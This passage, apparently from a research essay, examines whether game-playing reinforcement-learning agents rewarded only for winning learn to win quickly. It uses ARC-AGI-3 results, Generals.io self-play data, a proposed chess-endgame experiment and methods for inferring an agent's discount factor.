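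AI systems have improved quickly on this measure. In March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reported that the model scored 98.6% at its highest reasoning setting and 99.9% at a lower one. At the highest setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100%.

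These results came from a set-up that preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the same reasoning setting in the standard set-up, which carried forward only the notes the model selected. The 36-point difference between set-ups for the same model is a reason not to compare action counts from different tests. In the separate competition for systems that run offline on limited hardware, the winning score was 72.56%.

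A low score can mean slow wins or unfinished levels. ARC Prize found that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game, and otherwise tends not to solve it. ARC Prize had expected AI to solve games but use many more actions than people need.

The benchmark provides little evidence about win-only rewards, because its score explicitly favours short solutions. Its games also test how fast a player learns the rules, whereas a trained chess program already has the rules. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents are not trained on the test games. They try short batches of actions and record confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. Any actions this saves come from working out the rules sooner, not from a learned habit of finishing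 won games quickly.

### Why self-play length is ambiguous

Self-play training improves both an agent's attack, which shortens games, and its defence, which lengthens them, so the average game length can rise or fall. The invented figures below give the average number of moves that an early and a late version of an agent need to win against each other's defence.

| | Early version defends | Late version defends |
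|---|---|---|
| Early version attacks | 60 | 110 |
| Late version attacks | 30 | 70 |

In self-play, each version of the agent plays only against an equal, and the average game lengthens from 60 to 70 moves even though the late version wins in fewer moves than the early one against both the early and the late defence. Saving versions of the agent during training and playing them against the same frozen opponents solves this problem.

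The Generals.io agent shows why such a comparison matters. To check their simulator, Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 random games from the public ladder. These games totaled 3,884,961 turns, or about 388 per game, compared with about 730 in the agent's self-play. The difference alone doesn't show that the superhuman agent takes nearly twice as long as people do.

But in 3,764 of the ladder games, one player resigned, so the winner never had to capture the enemy base. Ladder players are also often unevenly matched, while the two players in self-play are always equally strong. The sample left out games shorter than 50 turns, which makes the ladder average slightly too high. The two averages therefore measure different things, but these differences don't show whether the agent is fast or slow.

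Average game length during the agent's training would also be hard to interpret. Training began with the two bases only 2 to 6 steps apart, because an untrained agent rarely finds a distant base by chance. The distance then increased in five stages to between 17 and 28 steps, as the agent got better at beating an opponent that moved at random. The greater distance would tend to make games longer even if the agent never wasted a turn.

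Better measurements would be easy to make. In one experiment, Straka and colleagues rated 120 saved versions of the agent by playing 256 games between every pair. Recording the lengths of such games would provide real figures for the table above. The researchers also released replays of the agent's 1,147 rated ladder games. Anyone could use these to plot wins by turn n against opponents of similar strength.

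Generals.io has no table of perfect play, but speed could be measured by counting the turns between first seeing the enemy base and capturing it. Players can't see the base until they get close to it, so this count would separate the speed of finishing from the time spent searching. It would still depend on how well the opponent defends, so the opponent would need to stay the same.

### An experiment to separate the mechanisms

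However fast the Generals.io agent plays, its published settings allow several explanations. Besides the turn limit, training used λ = 0.9 in the advantage estimates, which reduced the credit for a move 100 turns before the end to about 0.00003 while the value network was still untrained. The filter that kept only the quarter of moves with the largest advantages may have worked against speed, because it discarded many turns from games that were already decided, where an agent would practise finishing quickly.

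To tell the mechanisms apart, an experiment needs a game in which the fastest win is known, slow wins are possible and a careless move can spoil the win. The chess endgame of king and rook against king meets these conditions, and a careless move there can lose the rook or stalemate the opponent. Haque and colleagues' test set for this endgame has only 24,692 positions, so training many agents would be feasible.

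The experiment could run as follows.

1. Train agents to play the side with the rook, using a policy-gradient method. Checkmate earns 1 and any other ending earns 0. The defender follows the endgame table and holds out as long as possible. Some games start one move from mate, so that even an untrained agent sometimes wins.
2. Use a reference setting with γ = 1, λ = 1 and no added random moves. Turn off the fifty-move and repetition rules, which would act as clocks, and stop games only after 1,000 of the agent's moves, with a reward of 0.
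3. Change one setting at a time, and repeat each training run with at least ten random seeds.
4. Save each agent at regular intervals. Test every saved version from the same 1,000 won positions against the same defender, with no random moves and a limit of 200 moves.
5. Record the share of games won by each move and the number of ply wasted at each decision.

Each mechanism predicts a different pattern.

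| Mechanism | Change from the reference setting | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | γ = 0.99 | Less waste, which stays low as training continues |
| Step limit | 20 of the agent's moves | Less waste if unfinished games count as 0, little change if training bootstraps at the cut-off |
| Risk of mistakes | 5% random moves in training | Less waste where all moves are equally risky, but longer routes where those are safer |
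| Backward spread of value | λ = 0 in the value updates | Less waste early in training, but no lasting preference |
| Smaller credit for early moves | λ = 0.9 in the policy updates | Less waste only while value estimates are poor |

The last two rows need separate values of λ for the value network and the policy, as in VAPO. With a single λ, a change in speed could come from either. In the reference setting, the five mechanisms should have little effect apart from the risk from the policy's own errors. Once that risk has faded, waste should depend mostly on chance and differ widely between seeds.

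Because there is a step limit, the experiment needs two more versions, one in which the agent sees how many moves remain and one in which it doesn't. Only the agent that can't see this number should hurry throughout the game.

A second set of runs would distinguish a lasting pressure toward faster wins from a head start that faster wins get only early in training. These runs begin with an agent that already wins reliably but slowly, and a value network that accurately predicts its results. Discounting, random moves or a tight step limit should each gradually shorten the agent's wins. The backward spread of value and a low λ should have almost no effect, because both matter only while the network is still learning its values.

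The design can also test whether a hazard works like a discount. One group trains with γ = 0.99. Another trains with γ = 1, but after each of the agent's moves that doesn't win, the program has a 1% chance of declaring a draw. The best policy is the same in both groups. If one group still learns to win in fewer moves, the difference must come from how the algorithm learns, perhaps because random draws make the results noisier.

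Ten seeds are justified because training runs vary a great deal. In Straka and colleagues' filtering experiment, five runs with identical settings finished between 1,669 and 2,133 Elo. Thousands of test games from one run can't show whether another run would behave the same way, so the analysis should treat each run as one observation. It should also compare agents with similar win rates, since a change may shorten wins just by making agents stronger.

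### Inferring a discount factor from behaviour

A tester who doesn't know how an agent was trained may want to infer its discount factor, γ, from its moves, a problem that Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues studied. In a simple example, one option gives a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, while the other gives nothing now and a reward of 1 on every later step. The second is worth γ/(1 − γ), so an agent that chooses it must have a γ of at least 0.5.

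Their general method relies on Smallwood's result that, in a finite problem, the range of γ from 0 up to 1 divides into a finite number of intervals with one best policy in each. The best policies in neighbouring intervals differ in only one state. To find the interval for an observed policy, the method takes every policy that differs from it in one state and solves for the values of γ at which the two policies are equally good. It keeps the values at which the observed policy is optimal, then checks which of the intervals between them also make it optimal.

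The answer is a range of γ, which can be wide. In an example with four states and two actions, the best policy changes only at γ = 0.38 and γ = 0.91, so an agent that follows the last of the three policies could have any γ from 0.91 up to 1. If the tester allows a tolerance of 0.1 below the best possible value, the same policy fits any γ from 0.09 up. The method also requires the tester to know the rewards and the agent's choice in every state.

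Games that reward only winning also make it hard to tell how heavily an agent discounts future rewards. Any discount makes the faster of two certain wins worth more, so seeing an agent choose the faster win doesn't show how large its discount is. An agent that chooses the slower win either doesn't discount future rewards or is making mistakes.

To measure γ, the tester has to offer the agent a faster win that comes with a drawback. Suppose the agent can choose between a certain win in 9 moves and a gamble that wins in 3 moves with probability p and otherwise ends in a draw. The options are equally good when p × γ³ = γ⁹, which gives γ = p^(1/6). If the agent refuses the gamble at p = 0.94 and accepts it at p = 0.95, its γ lies between about 0.990 and 0.991.

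Even this result is only an effective discount, because with a constant hazard h the agent's choices depend on γ and h only through the product γ(1 − h). Retraining the agent with a different hazard could separate the two, because the effective discount would change while γ stayed the same.

### Whether stronger agents win faster

Agents should win faster as they get stronger while they are still learning to win, but the incentive to win quickly weakens once they rarely make mistakes. Speed and strength may therefore be clearly correlated among weak agents and almost uncorrelated among strong ones, which a single correlation across all agents would hide.

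Comparing players' game lengths on a public ladder can't show who plays faster, because the site matches players by strength, so stronger players meet opponents who take longer to beat. The Generals.io agent won 88.4% of its games against people rated below 80 and 69.6% against those rated 100 or more. If its wins against the second group took longer, the reason could be their better defence.

Some evidence also suggests that a hurried style can be weak. An earlier Generals.io agent received additional rewards during the game, and its developers reported that without them self-play settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. The agent with the extra rewards beat the one without them in 71.9% of games. The later agent became superhuman on a win-only reward, so that reward doesn't always lead to such a style. Aggressive play also isn't always fast, because a failed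 attack can lead to a long game.

Leela Chess Zero allows a cleaner test because search changes its strength without changing its network. In the four-piece endgames, searching with 400 simulations removed 98.5% of the strong network's mistakes. Comparing the ply wasted in the same positions with and without search would show whether the stronger play is also faster. The test should cover only positions in which both versions keep the win, so that neither gets credit for a move that looks fast but gives up the win.

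The result could also depend on the test's rules. Schmidt and colleagues' agents rewarded only for the game's outcome lost points against a perfect player because they let winning positions run to the move limit. With a longer limit, the same moves might not have lost them any points, and the link between speed and measured strength would have been weaker.
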